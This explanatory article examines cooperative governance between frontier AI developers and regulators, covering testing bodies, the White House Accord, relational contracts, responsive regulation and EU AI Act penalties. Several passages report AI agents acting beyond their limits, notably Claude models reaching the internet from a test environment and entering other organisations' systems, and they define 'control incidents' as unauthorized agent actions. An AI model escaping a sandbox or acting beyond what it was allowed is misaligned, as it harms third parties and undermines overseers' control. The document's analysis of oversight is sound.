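# Cooperative governance arrangements between AI developers and government regulators

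## What cooperative arrangements between developers and regulators are

Cooperative governance arrangements are the agreements, reporting channels and regular meetings through which AI companies and public authorities jointly deal with the risks of AI models. The companies are frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build models at or near the highest level of capability. Under some arrangements, government staff test a model before its public release. Under others, companies promise to keep certain controls in place or to tell a particular office when a system misbehaves. Most arrangements are only a few years old, and many cannot be enforced in court.

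### Why the two sides deal with each other

A developer knows how it trained a model, what the model did in internal tests and which safeguards failed. Officials know what the developer tells them and what they can find out by testing the model themselves. This difference is called an information asymmetry. But a government, unlike a company, can pass laws, levy fines and take products off the market.

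The governance researcher Jade Leung described this problem in a 2018 talk. She granted that only states can legislate and that they have the clearest mandate to protect the public. But she argued that laws are written as if a technology will not change, and that few officials know enough to judge where AI is heading, so governments tend either to clamp down early out of fear or to do too little too late. Companies, she said, see new results as they come in and already work across borders. She concluded that companies should lead at first. As an example, she pointed to firms that make synthetic DNA, which began screening customers' orders for malicious use on their own initiative, a couple of years before US policy addressed the issue.

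That is a favourable example, and Leung did not claim that companies would be enough. She conceded that their incentives can diverge from the public's, and that an outside organisation is often needed to check whether they keep their commitments. It is hard to dispute her narrower point that officials who write rules for AI without drawing on what developers know will probably target the wrong thing.

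Governments have since hired their own testers, on very different scales, which makes them less dependent on what companies choose to show them. A testing body is a government unit that evaluates AI models but cannot itself forbid their release, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is in the Commerce Department and began as the US AI Safety Institute. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following an executive order that tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" for AI. For now the two terms mean the same thing, as *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains. The American center has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

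### What collaborative governance means

This approach to governing is older than AI and developed largely in disputes over water, forests and other local resources. The political scientists Ansell and Gash, in *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice* (2008), define it strictly, with six requirements. A public agency must start the forum, and the participants must include people from outside government, who must share in the decision rather than only give advice. The forum must be formal and meet as a group, aim at consensus (even if it often falls short), and deal with public policy or public management. An agency that asks companies for comments and then decides alone does not meet this definition.

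Hardly any arrangement in AI would qualify either. When a testing body examines one company's model, there is no collective forum, and the testers and the company may decide nothing together. A looser definition fits better. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a report on the risks of advanced AI, describes collaboration as the exchange of reliable information and commitments. Collaborative governance in this sense is decision-making in which public bodies and private parties make such exchanges, rather than one only commanding the other. Reliability matters because an official can trust a test she has run herself far more than a company's press release.

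Ansell and Gash collected 137 cases to find out when collaboration works. They first tried to code the cases for statistical analysis, but gave up because the researchers who wrote them up had used different terms and left out different details. They then built a model from some of the cases, tested it on a random batch of others, revised it and repeated the process.

Their first condition concerns the balance between the parties. If one party lacks the skill, money or organisation to take part properly, stronger parties can manipulate the process unless someone deliberately strengthens the weaker one. In many of their examples, the weaker party is an environmental group facing an industry. With AI, the agency may be the weaker party, at least in knowledge, and strengthening it means paying for government experts and computing power.

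The parties also need a reason to keep cooperating, since anyone who can get what they want elsewhere will be tempted to leave. In a Nevada dispute over a tortoise, collaboration succeeded after a court refused to cancel the animal's emergency listing as endangered, which ruled out winning through the courts instead. In Ontario, companies with informal access to senior officials defeated an attempt at collaborative policymaking on job training and workplace safety. AI raises a similar concern, because in much of the world a developer can release a model without any official's agreement, and the heads of the largest US developers meet the president in person.

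If the parties have clashed before, collaboration is unlikely to succeed unless they depend heavily on each other or someone takes the time to rebuild trust. Clear ground rules, leaders the parties respect, and visible early results, which Ansell and Gash call "small wins", also help. Even when a law compels companies to take part, they still need to be committed to the process. Collaboration also suits parties who must deal with each other repeatedly, because a party that cheats will have to face the others again. AI meets this condition fairly well, since a developer that releases a new model every few months keeps returning to the same officials. This allows for a relational contract, which both sides keep because they value the relationship rather than because a court enforces it.

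These findings need some caution because American cases and natural-resource cases are overrepresented, and very few of the underlying studies measured whether the resulting policy was any good. Most assessed whether the parties bargained in good faith, reached agreement and liked the process. Ansell and Gash therefore say they cannot tell from their cases whether collaboration works better than the alternatives, which are a contest between interest groups or an agency deciding alone. They also think collaboration is probably a poor strategy when an agency must decide quickly, which may be their most awkward conclusion for AI. They add that time spent reaching agreement at the start can save time in carrying it out.

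Critch and Krueger do see a safety argument for collaboration. Each of two institutions might accept some danger to the public for the sake of its own aims. A disaster would hurt both, so if both take part in the decision, public safety has two advocates and each can check the other's favourite risks. But more exchange, they warn, does not guarantee a safer result, and they name four pitfalls:

- Fragility: institutions that depend on each other can fail together. A testing body that ran all its tests on a developer's own software would miss whatever that software missed.
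- Interference: the two operations become entangled and produce errors that nobody expected.
- Collusion: the partners gain too much power over competitors or the public. Large developers might, for instance, help to design a test that small rivals cannot afford.
- Groupthink: people bend their beliefs to fit the group. Officials and engineers who meet every week may start to think of themselves as one team.

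Critch and Krueger add that when more parties are involved, responsibility can become so diffuse that nobody deals with a danger everyone knows about. They reason mostly from scenarios and do not settle when collaboration works better than separate oversight.

### A dangerous capability two weeks before release

In a hypothetical example, a developer plans to release a model on day 15. On day 1, its security staff discover that the model can find unknown flaws in software that hospitals use and write working attacks that exploit them.

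Suppose first that the developer and the government agreed in writing months ago on a shared goal, that no model that can do this goes on general release until its safeguards withstand expert attack. Then the only question on day 1 is whether the safeguards hold. Without such a goal, the developer's staff may see the model as a tool that helps hospitals find their flaws first, while officials see it as a weapon. Both views are reasonable, and the two sides can easily spend the two weeks arguing about which is right.

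The next part of the arrangement is an information channel. Each side has a named contact and a secure way to pass material, and both have agreed in advance what the developer sends and what officials may do with it. On day 2 the developer hands over its test records and gives a testing body access to the model for a pre-deployment evaluation, which is a test of a model's capabilities and safeguards before its public release. By day 6 the testers have reproduced the attacks and found a problem the developer had missed: the safeguards fail when a user splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking steps. Without a channel, lawyers would spend the first week on confidentiality, or officials would learn of the capability, perhaps from a hospital, only after release.

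On day 6 the testers and the developer's safety staff agree that the model is not ready, but none of them can move the release date. They need escalation, which means passing a problem from working staff to people with the authority to decide, by a set route and within a set time. Suppose an unsolved problem must go to the developer's head of safety and the director of the testing body after two days, and to the chief executive and a minister after four. The chief executive then hears on day 10 and has five days to postpone the release. Without the rule, a warning stays with a product manager who wants the launch to go ahead, a memo on the government side waits for the next monthly meeting, and the people who could postpone the release do not know about the problem.

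Real arrangements develop some of these parts more fully than others. In October 2026 CAISI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The document defines a "control incident" as, roughly, a significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks the operator's limits, as the National Law Review explains in *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). It also covers near-misses. This gives the two sides part of a shared goal, because they can at least agree on what they are trying to prevent. The agencies provide a channel by inviting companies to share details of incidents and near-misses with CAISI and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They also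 advise companies to start or resume a risky run only once senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. That advice covers escalation within the company, but not who in government must act on a report or by when.

### Who can say no

If the chief executive hears the warning on day 10 and decides to release anyway, what happens next depends on the kind of public body involved.

A regulator can forbid actions or impose fines. The Associated Press compares AI with cars, which a federal agency crash-tests. The agency publishes the data and then sets national safety standards. In the hypothetical case, a regulator with similar powers over AI could order a delay, and the developer would have to obey or go to court.

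A testing body can only measure and advise. If it finds that a developer's safeguards fail, it can report this to the developer and to other parts of government. If the developer ignores the finding, the testing body can do nothing more except publicize it, where its agreement with the developer allows that.

A political office, such as a minister's or a president's staff, can press developers informally. One example is the Super Intelligence Force, a US task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force has 120 days from early October to send the president its recommendations and has already told developers to report incidents. It is also considering mandatory reporting, according to *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (MeriTalk, 2026). In the same article, Clayton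 says that after Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing, the government immediately told the company to help those affected patch their systems. A company has good reason to listen to such a call, but informal pressure follows no fixed procedure and can stop when the official loses interest or leaves.

The boundaries between these bodies can be unclear. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That could give the testers closer contact with people in power, or expose their findings to political influence.

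In the United States, the government side now consists mainly of CAISI and the White House. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). By early August, the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). On 29 September 2026, six US technology companies also signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on controls and audits. The signers are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and they met officials again in December to set dates for carrying it out (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The United Kingdom relies on its testing body. The European Union has a regulator, which enforces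 the AI Act, and a voluntary Code of Practice that helps companies comply with it.

| | Who takes part | Voluntary? | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | White House, CAISI, the six Accord signers and other developers | Yes | The developer; these arrangements give officials no veto |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute and developers that give it access | Yes | The developer; the Institute can only advise |
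| European Union | European Commission and developers that sell in the EU | The Act is binding, the Code is voluntary | The developer, or the Commission by restricting or withdrawing a model |

Voluntary commitments can still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter point out that such commitments can, over time, shape what people expect of a reasonable company, which may matter even for companies that never signed.

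### Four views of how close the two sides should be

Supporters of voluntary partnership think that companies share more, and sooner, when they won't be punished for being candid. Others want cooperation backed by legal penalties. Their usual model is responsive regulation, in which regulators start with persuasion and move to penalties if the firm does not cooperate. People who would keep regulators at a distance from developers worry most about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. There is also a case for putting independent bodies between developers and regulators, especially auditors who check developers' safety claims and report on them.

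The four camps disagree about what regulators learn from developers, whether warnings reach people who can act on them, and whether cooperation speeds up or slows decisions. They also disagree about whether cooperation earns trust or weakens the regulator's independence, and whether it can last once firms are competing hard.

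## The case for voluntary partnership

People who favour voluntary partnership argue that any rules officials write for AI now will soon be outdated, and that companies will share information with officials who work with them that they would withhold from officials who might prosecute them.

The US administration first framed the debate over AI rules in terms of speed. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House described the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", mainly against China. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the administration believed at the time that a hands-off policy gave the country the best chance of winning. On this view, the harm from a bad rule goes far beyond the money companies spend complying with it.

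The administration has since become more worried about security, but it still prefers voluntary measures. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary review in which companies can give officials thirty days before a frontier model's release to check it for cybersecurity threats, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) reports that the White House has also proposed a national policy framework that would create no new regulatory bodies, though this comes from a machine-written summary that an editor has not yet reviewed.

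Legislators could write a rule that misses its target. If a law passed in early 2025 had required developers to test each finished model for dangerous knowledge just before release, a developer could have obeyed it fully and still had the accidents that companies disclosed in 2026, which happened during testing itself. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. A legislature would have struggled to act as quickly as these three companies, which signed the White House Accord less than three weeks after Anthropic's fourth case became public. The Accord covers models during training as well as after release and has a clause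 on this kind of incident.

The argument about candour is that companies will share more with a body that cannot punish them. An engineer who finds a failed safeguard usually writes it down before she fully understands it. If a prosecutor could later use her notes, the company's lawyers have a reason to keep them short and hand over as few as the law allows. A testing body without the power to punish has a better chance of seeing the rough notes while there is still time to fix the model. CAISI's incident practices of October 2026 are consistent with this argument, since they invite companies to report near-misses, which few would volunteer to an agency that might fine them. The testing framework that the White House completed in August is too. Companies that submit models early get confidentiality and intellectual property protection in return, according to the commentator Goryachev (2026)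 in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*.

People can favor voluntary partnership without believing that laws are always a mistake. The signers of the Accord committed to its measures while accepting that it may eventually make sense to turn them into law. The most persuasive version of the case is probably that companies and officials can try out a set of controls, find out which ones work, and leave legislation until they know what it should contain.

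### Promises that no court enforces

Economists studied a similar problem in business contracts long before anyone applied it to AI. When one company hires another for several years, they cannot foresee everything that might happen, so their contract will have gaps. Frydlinger and Hart (2023), in *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, cite the Covid-19 pandemic as an event that many firms' contracts did not cover. Longer contracts do not solve this. The contract between General Motors and its workers' union once ran to 1,700 pages, and the two sides still relied on informal agreements to cover important gaps.

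That example comes from *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2002), which studies the informal agreements, or relational contracts, that fill such gaps. One advantage they have over formal contracts is that partners can act on anything they both know, whereas a court can enforce only terms that the parties wrote down beforehand and can prove afterwards. For instance, a government tester and a developer's engineer might both see that a safeguard is flimsy, even though they could not prove it to a judge and could not have defined "flimsy" a year earlier. Informal agreements can still be precise, and Baker and colleagues point out that the parties often need to understand them very clearly.

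The drawback is that the agreement has to enforce itself. Each side will keep its promise only if breaking it would cost more in lost future benefits than it would gain today. In symbols, a promise holds if

one-off gain from breaking it ≤ d/(1 − d) × value the relationship adds per period

where d is the weight a party gives to the next period compared with this one. If the relationship adds 20 in every future period, the next period's 20 is worth 20 × d today, the one after that is worth 20 × d², and so on. The whole series adds up to 20 × d/(1 − d). Baker and colleagues use an interest rate, r, instead of d. The two versions are equivalent, because d equals 1/(1 + r) and so d/(1 − d) equals 1/r.

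Suppose a developer has promised to let a testing body examine each new model before release. Skipping the test this time would let the developer launch early and gain 100. Good relations with the government are worth 20 per period to the developer.

- If d is 0.9, then d/(1 − d) is 9 and the future relationship is worth 180. This is more than 100, so the developer keeps its promise.
- If d is 0.8, then d/(1 − d) is 4 and the future relationship is worth only 80. The developer skips the test.

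The tipping point is a d of about 0.83. The company is equally honest in both cases, but a fairly small drop in how much it cares about the future more than halves the relationship's value to it.

Like impatience, the risk that the relationship will end can lower d, because d then includes the chance that the relationship survives. If the developer starts with a d of 0.9 but comes to think there is a one-in-ten chance each period that a new administration will scrap the arrangement, its effective d falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and the future is worth about 85. The promise now fails, although neither side has done anything wrong. A close rival can also make the promise fail by making an early launch more valuable.

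The 20 is what the relationship adds to what the developer would have without it, so a company that would do almost as well alone has little to lose if it ends. Baker and colleagues show that even a mediocre fallback can make every worthwhile relational contract impossible. This is a problem for a government that opposes regulation on principle. If companies expect no new rules however they behave, avoiding new rules is not a benefit of cooperating, and the government has to offer something else, such as useful test results, early warning of threats or political goodwill.

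Voluntary partnership also requires the company to trust the government. Officials who have promised confidentiality may still want to use a company's records to get press coverage or build a legal case. The company will share its rough notes only if it thinks the officials value the relationship more than those gains.

All these figures are invented, and the real ones would be hard to measure. Baker and colleagues built their model to explain when a company should own its supplier rather than buy from it, so it describes two parties trading a product. A testing agreement involves no sale, and its benefits go largely to the public, who are not a party to it. But the basic logic still applies, and it gives supporters of partnership a clear aim, which is to make the relationship valuable and make both sides expect it to last.

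### Putting the relationship into the contract

Some lawyers and economists think parties can strengthen a relationship by writing its principles into an enforceable contract. David Frydlinger, a Swedish lawyer, and Oliver Hart, a Harvard economist, call this a formal relational contract. They presented the idea to managers in 2019 with Kate Vitasek of the University of Tennessee.

The parties meet face to face and build the contract one step at a time. They begin with a shared vision of what they want the relationship to achieve. Then they commit to six guiding principles: loyalty, equity, honesty, integrity, autonomy and reciprocity. Loyalty means treating the other side's interests as comparable in importance to one's own, and equity means dividing resources and risks proportionately. Next they settle responsibilities, performance measures and prices, which must all fit the principles.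 Finally they agree on how to manage the day-to-day relationship, often through joint committees at more than one level, so that working staff settle routine matters and pass the hard ones up to executives. The written contract contains the whole agreement, including the vision and the principles.

Frydlinger and Hart use a model to explain why this might work. In the model, an unexpected event makes the contract unfair to one side. Their running example is a health authority that pays a group of doctors a fixed budget before the doctors' workload unexpectedly rises. The authority could make a concession, such as paying for more staff. Each side tends to judge fairness in its own favour, so the authority thinks it owes nothing and the doctors think it owes them full relief. When the doctors do not get it, they retaliate in small ways that no contract can forbid, which the economists call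 shading.

Some made-up figures show how the losses add up. Suppose full relief would be worth 100 to the doctors and leave the authority 60 worse off, for a joint gain of 40. If the authority refuses, the two sides miss that gain. The doctors also feel cheated of 100, and if they retaliate by half that amount, the authority loses another 50, bringing the total loss to 90. Now suppose the guiding principles lead each side to give some weight to the other's position, so that the authority thinks 40% of full relief is fair and the doctors think 70% is. If the authority grants 40%, the two sides miss 60% of the joint gain, which is 24. The doctors feel cheated of only 30, so the authority loses 15 to retaliation, and the total loss falls to 39.

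The same thing could easily happen between a developer and a testing body. If an AI model shows a dangerous ability that nobody planned for, and the testers make demands that the developer thinks unreasonable, the developer's staff can still answer every question while offering nothing extra. An important limit of Frydlinger and Hart's theoretical model is that its conclusions depend on the principles making each side care more about the other. That assumption has to be tested with evidence.

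Most of the evidence comes from a handful of business relationships. The best documented is between the health authority on Vancouver Island in Canada and South Island Hospitalists, a group of doctors who care for hospital patients. Between 2000 and 2014 they held four rounds of increasingly bitter contract talks, according to Vested (2022), the organisation that promotes the method. The hospital doctors' workload grew as fewer family doctors treated their own patients in hospital. They repeatedly asked for more paid hours but did not get them. Some eventually refused to take responsibility for admitting patients from the emergency room, and in 2015 the administration temporarily suspended some of them.

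The authority's chief financial officer then suggested the new method, and the doctors agreed to a three-day workshop because, according to Vested, they had "nothing to lose". Five doctors and five administrators led the work on a new contract, which the parties signed in July 2018.

It has since survived two surprises. Canada had legalised medical assistance in dying while the parties were drafting the contract, but they knew too little about how the law would work to provide for it. In the past they would have fought over whether this was extra work, but they report that this time they looked for a fair answer together. When Covid-19 arrived, the hospitals sent home less seriously ill patients, and patient numbers fell by 60%, although those who stayed were sicker. The doctors rearranged their schedules and accepted fewer paid hours, and all kept their jobs. Jean Maskey, one of the doctors,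 told Frydlinger and Hart that the guiding principles are "at the root of why our relationship is no longer contentious".

A second case more closely resembles AI testing. The consulting firm Accenture hired ISS to run its Dutch offices and paid it according to its scores on a set of performance measures. People the researchers interviewed said that ISS "gamed the system" by performing especially well in the periods when Accenture was measuring. Accenture gave poor marks for work that met the contract but did not exceed it. After the two companies adopted guiding principles in 2017, this behaviour seems to have stopped. A developer that put its safety effort only where it expected a government test would be acting much as ISS did.

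These cases are limited evidence for the method. Frydlinger has been developing it since 2012 and advises companies that use it, although he did not work on these deals. Vitasek's university created the business model from which the method grew, and she helped with several of the interviews. Frydlinger and Hart acknowledge that they cannot know what would have happened otherwise, or how much the principles mattered compared with the rest of the process. In autumn 2015, before trying the new method, both sides on Vancouver Island had also changed some of the people involved, and the new negotiators alone might have improved matters.

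Applying the method to AI raises a further difficulty. In each case, one party was paying the other, and the parties wrote their principles into a contract that a court could enforce. A developer does not depend on a testing body for its income, and courts cannot enforce many of its agreements with government. So the cases support the idea that written principles help people deal with surprises, but they provide much less evidence about whether principles are enough without money or law.

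### What AI companies want from a government contract

Defence purchasing provides some evidence about AI companies themselves. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) examines why these companies choose to work with the US Department of Defense or stay away. The department can buy AI in two main ways. An ordinary contract follows the federal purchasing rules, which fix many of the terms, and usually starts from a list of requirements. Under a more flexible agreement, called an "other transaction", the department describes a problem, companies propose solutions, and the two sides negotiate the terms.

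Bowne invited 370 US companies to take an online survey, and 111 completed it. He then interviewed people from 15 of them. About 69% of those surveyed disagreed that fixed requirements and milestones are better than working in adjustable steps, and 11% agreed. About 96% said it was very or extremely important to discuss the customer's problem before a contract is awarded. About three-quarters had a good opinion of the department as a customer, but none of the 15 interviewees liked the way it does business.

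A complaint from a director at a large technology company illustrates the argument that fixed terms go out of date. He described a contract that took several years to award. By the time it began, he said, "the things that we promised, we wouldn't even want to deliver", because the hardware was obsolete.

The survey also gives some evidence that companies will trust a government partner. More than four-fifths of the companies said that being able to negotiate intellectual property rights was very or extremely important. Most interviewees did not expect the department to steal their ideas, although they had often feared this from commercial customers. If large developers feel the same way, the confidentiality terms in the government's testing framework may matter more to them than the framework's broader aims.

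But the study has limits. The companies volunteered, and Bowne had no complete list of AI firms from which to draw a random sample, so he warns against applying the percentages to the whole industry. About 84% of the companies would count as small businesses under federal rules, which makes most of them very different from OpenAI or Google. Almost a quarter had never carried out a defence contract. Bowne told participants that he worked for the department, which may have made some of them more polite. He asked directly whether companies preferred ordinary contracts to flexible ones, and more disagreed than agreed, but nearly half had no view. He left the question out of his analysis because many probably did not know enough about the two types to compare them.

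Bowne also studied what attracts sellers, and sellers naturally like flexible terms. A company that enjoys solving problems with a customer may be much less open when an official asks about a dangerous fault in its main product.

### The White House Accord as a set of shared goals

The White House Accord is the most prominent attempt so far to put voluntary partnership into practice. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and it keeps the United States on a path of self-regulation, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The text is one page long, followed by a page of signatures. It sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, as Mascellino describes them:

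- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. This includes risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It should also make sure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal checking team.** Its staff test whether the controls work and whether the company has fixed the problems it found.
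- **An independent auditor.** Someone from outside the company assesses the same controls.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and good practices.

The agreement is useful as a statement of shared goals. Companies and officials had argued about AI risk for years before the heads of six rival firms and a president who dislikes regulation agreed on a list of dangers and on who inside a company should watch for them. The layers also let a worried auditor go to the directors without asking the product team first.

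The Accord still lacks much of what a formal relational contract contains, though. All four layers are duties of the companies, and the government promises nothing comparable in return. The parties have no agreed principles for settling disagreements, such as whether a model's behaviour was "unintended". The Accord also creates no new regulatory requirements. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

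The Super Intelligence Force, which the president announced the following Sunday, filled part of the gap by giving the companies someone to deal with. Jay Clayton leads it with Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, which gives companies a short route to the person with the most power and a strong reason to stay on good terms. This arrangement also ties the relationship closely to one administration, which lowers d for any company that looks beyond the next election.

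The choice of leaders is slightly at odds with the argument about candour. The Federal Trade Commission investigates companies and takes them to court, so one of the partnership's leaders is also, in effect, a prosecutor. A developer might reasonably wonder whether Ferguson would use an embarrassing incident report against it. The president also gave the Force the job of ensuring that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology, which its leaders may find hard to reconcile with asking a company to delay a release.

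On 3 December 2026 the Force's leaders met the six companies and set dates for four goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes these goals as central to the Accord. Reuters reports the details from a White House statement. Some of these terms would be much easier to check than others.

| What the companies agreed to do | By when | What an outsider could check |
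|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team exists, if the company names its members, but not how much influence it has |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name and the date of hiring; the quality of the audit is much harder to judge |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | The announcement itself |
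| Have minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 | Very little, unless the company publishes the standards |
| Aim to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Whether the committee met, if the company says so |

The wording on the board review is weaker than the rest. The companies "will aim to" hold the review by the end of January, so a company that tries and fails has still met the commitment. "Minimum standards" is also undefined until someone publishes the standards, and each of the six companies could interpret the term differently.

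The dates are still an improvement, because until December nobody could say a company was late. Meeting them would also produce the kind of early, visible result that helped collaboration in Ansell and Gash's cases. If all six companies have named an auditor by the new year, each will have some reason to believe the others are serious.

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that there is no penalty if a company misses a date. The president could criticise the company or stop taking its calls, and its rivals could point out that they had kept their promises. A company could face legal trouble for deceiving the public if it falsely claimed to have hired an auditor, but probably not for admitting it was late.

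The self-enforcement condition suggests that promises are most at risk when a company has much to gain by breaking them. Most of the signers will probably hire an auditor, because skipping one would save only a fee and some staff time, a small gain compared with the president's goodwill. But if an auditor finds a serious fault a week before the release of a flagship model, the company could gain enormously by ignoring the finding, and the Accord gives no official the power to stop the release.

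## The case for cooperation backed by legal penalties

Advocates of legal penalties want a public body that can stop such a release, or at least penalize the company for it. They agree with supporters of voluntary partnership that officials learn more from a willing company than from a hostile one, but they think companies stay willing because the law penalizes refusal.

### Climbing the enforcement pyramid

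The best-known version of this argument is *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. They observe that companies obey the law for mixed reasons. Some managers want to behave responsibly, others comply only when it is profitable, and one company may employ both. A regulator that punishes every breach antagonises the responsible managers and loses their help, but if it relies only on persuasion, the others take advantage of it.

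Ayres and Braithwaite therefore draw the options as a pyramid, which the regulator climbs only while the firm refuses to cooperate. For a developer whose safeguards have failed a test, the climb would go roughly like this:

1. Persuasion: an official explains the problem and asks the developer to fix it by a certain date.
2. A warning letter: the regulator puts the breach on record and sets out what will follow.
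3. A civil penalty, usually a fine.
4. A criminal penalty: prosecutors charge the company or the managers responsible.
5. Suspension of the firm's licence. AI developers generally do not need a licence, so the nearest equivalent is an order to take the model off the market until the safeguards work.
6. Permanent loss of the licence, or a permanent ban on the model.

If the developer fixes the safeguards at any point, the regulator goes back to persuasion. The pyramid is widest at the bottom because most cases should end there.

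The most severe penalties matter even if the regulator rarely uses them, because companies take a polite request more seriously when they know what could follow. Lesser penalties matter too. A regulator that could only close companies down would have little influence over everyday breaches, because nobody would expect it to close a company over a late report.

Moving gradually from warnings to harsher penalties works only if there is enough time. If a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, a regulator could not spend months on warning letters and would have to start with one of its strongest sanctions.

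### Cooperating until the other side stops

The political scientist John Scholz had already worked out much of the logic in 1984, using a game between a regulator and a firm. The firm can comply in good faith or evade the rules. The regulator can be flexible about minor breaches or enforce every rule strictly. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the firm's listed first.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
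|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Firm evades | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the firm and the regulator meet only once, the firm does better by evading, whatever the regulator does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the regulator is lenient, and 1 instead of 0 if the regulator is strict. By the same reasoning, the regulator does better by being strict. They both end up with 1, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

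Repeated dealings change this. Suppose the regulator starts out flexible and is strict only in the round after the firm evades. A firm that evades once gets 5 instead of 3. In the next round the regulator is strict, and the firm has to comply and accept 0 instead of 3 to regain flexible treatment. Evading therefore gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so the firm will comply if d, the weight it gives to the next round, is more than two-thirds. The regulator faces the same choice, because a firm that is treated strictly even when it complies will stop complying.

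Legal powers matter here because they allow a heavy penalty in the strict round. Suppose a testing body without such powers can only withdraw its help, which leaves the firm with 2 in the next round instead of 3. The firm gains 2 by evading and loses at most 1, so a single evasion leaves it better off however much it values future rounds.

The game's main weakness when applied to AI is that it requires each side to see what the other did. A regulator might not discover for months that a developer had skipped a test. It might also mistake an honest failure for evasion and become strict with a firm that was cooperating, which could start a long quarrel.

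### When skipping a safeguard still pays

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine under the European Union's AI Act for a developer of general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier models, is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If it thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught, the expected cost of breaking the rules is €60 million, so a safeguard that costs €40 million is worth building. But if the safeguard instead cost €150 million in lost profit because it delayed a launch by a month, skipping it would save the company €90 million on average. The fine would then deter the company only if it thought the chance of being caught was at least 25%.

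This calculation overstates the likely fine because it assumes that the regulator always imposes the maximum. The cap also depends on turnover in the previous financial year. If the developer's turnover has since doubled to €40 billion, the same €600 million is only 1.5% of its current turnover.

The chance of being caught depends partly on how many people are looking. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its powers began. The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may raise the chance of detection more than a few extra inspectors would.

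An order to leave the market can cost a developer far more than a fine. Suppose the developer makes a quarter of its sales in the EU, or €5 billion a year, and the Commission keeps its models off the market for six months. The developer loses €2.5 billion in sales, or perhaps €2 billion after savings on computing. If the chance of such an order is 10%, the expected cost is €200 million, more than the €150 million the developer gains by skipping the safeguard. An order issued before launch works even better because it removes the reward for hurrying and protects the public before any damage occurs, whereas a fine comes afterward.

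But companies may doubt that a regulator would issue the order, because hospitals and businesses that rely on the model would suffer and the developer's home government might retaliate. If a company puts the chance of an order at 2%, the expected cost falls to €40 million and the threat is weaker than the fine. Ayres and Braithwaite want many steps so that the regulator always has a threat in proportion to the breach.

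### Which companies keep their promises

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by the legal scholar Jodi Short and the business scholar Michael Toffel, examines what makes companies follow through on promises to regulate themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. A company that comes forward is in effect promising to police itself. Short and Toffel used records from 1993 to 2003 on industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act to find out when such promises led to better compliance.

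Plants were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record were much less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation is useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

The finding about threats slightly complicates the case for penalties, because it suggests that regulators gain more from regularly inspecting a whole industry than from telling one company to sign or face prosecution. The signers of the White House Accord made their promises without facing an explicit legal penalty, but that is the easier condition to meet. They face no inspections comparable to those at a chemical plant.

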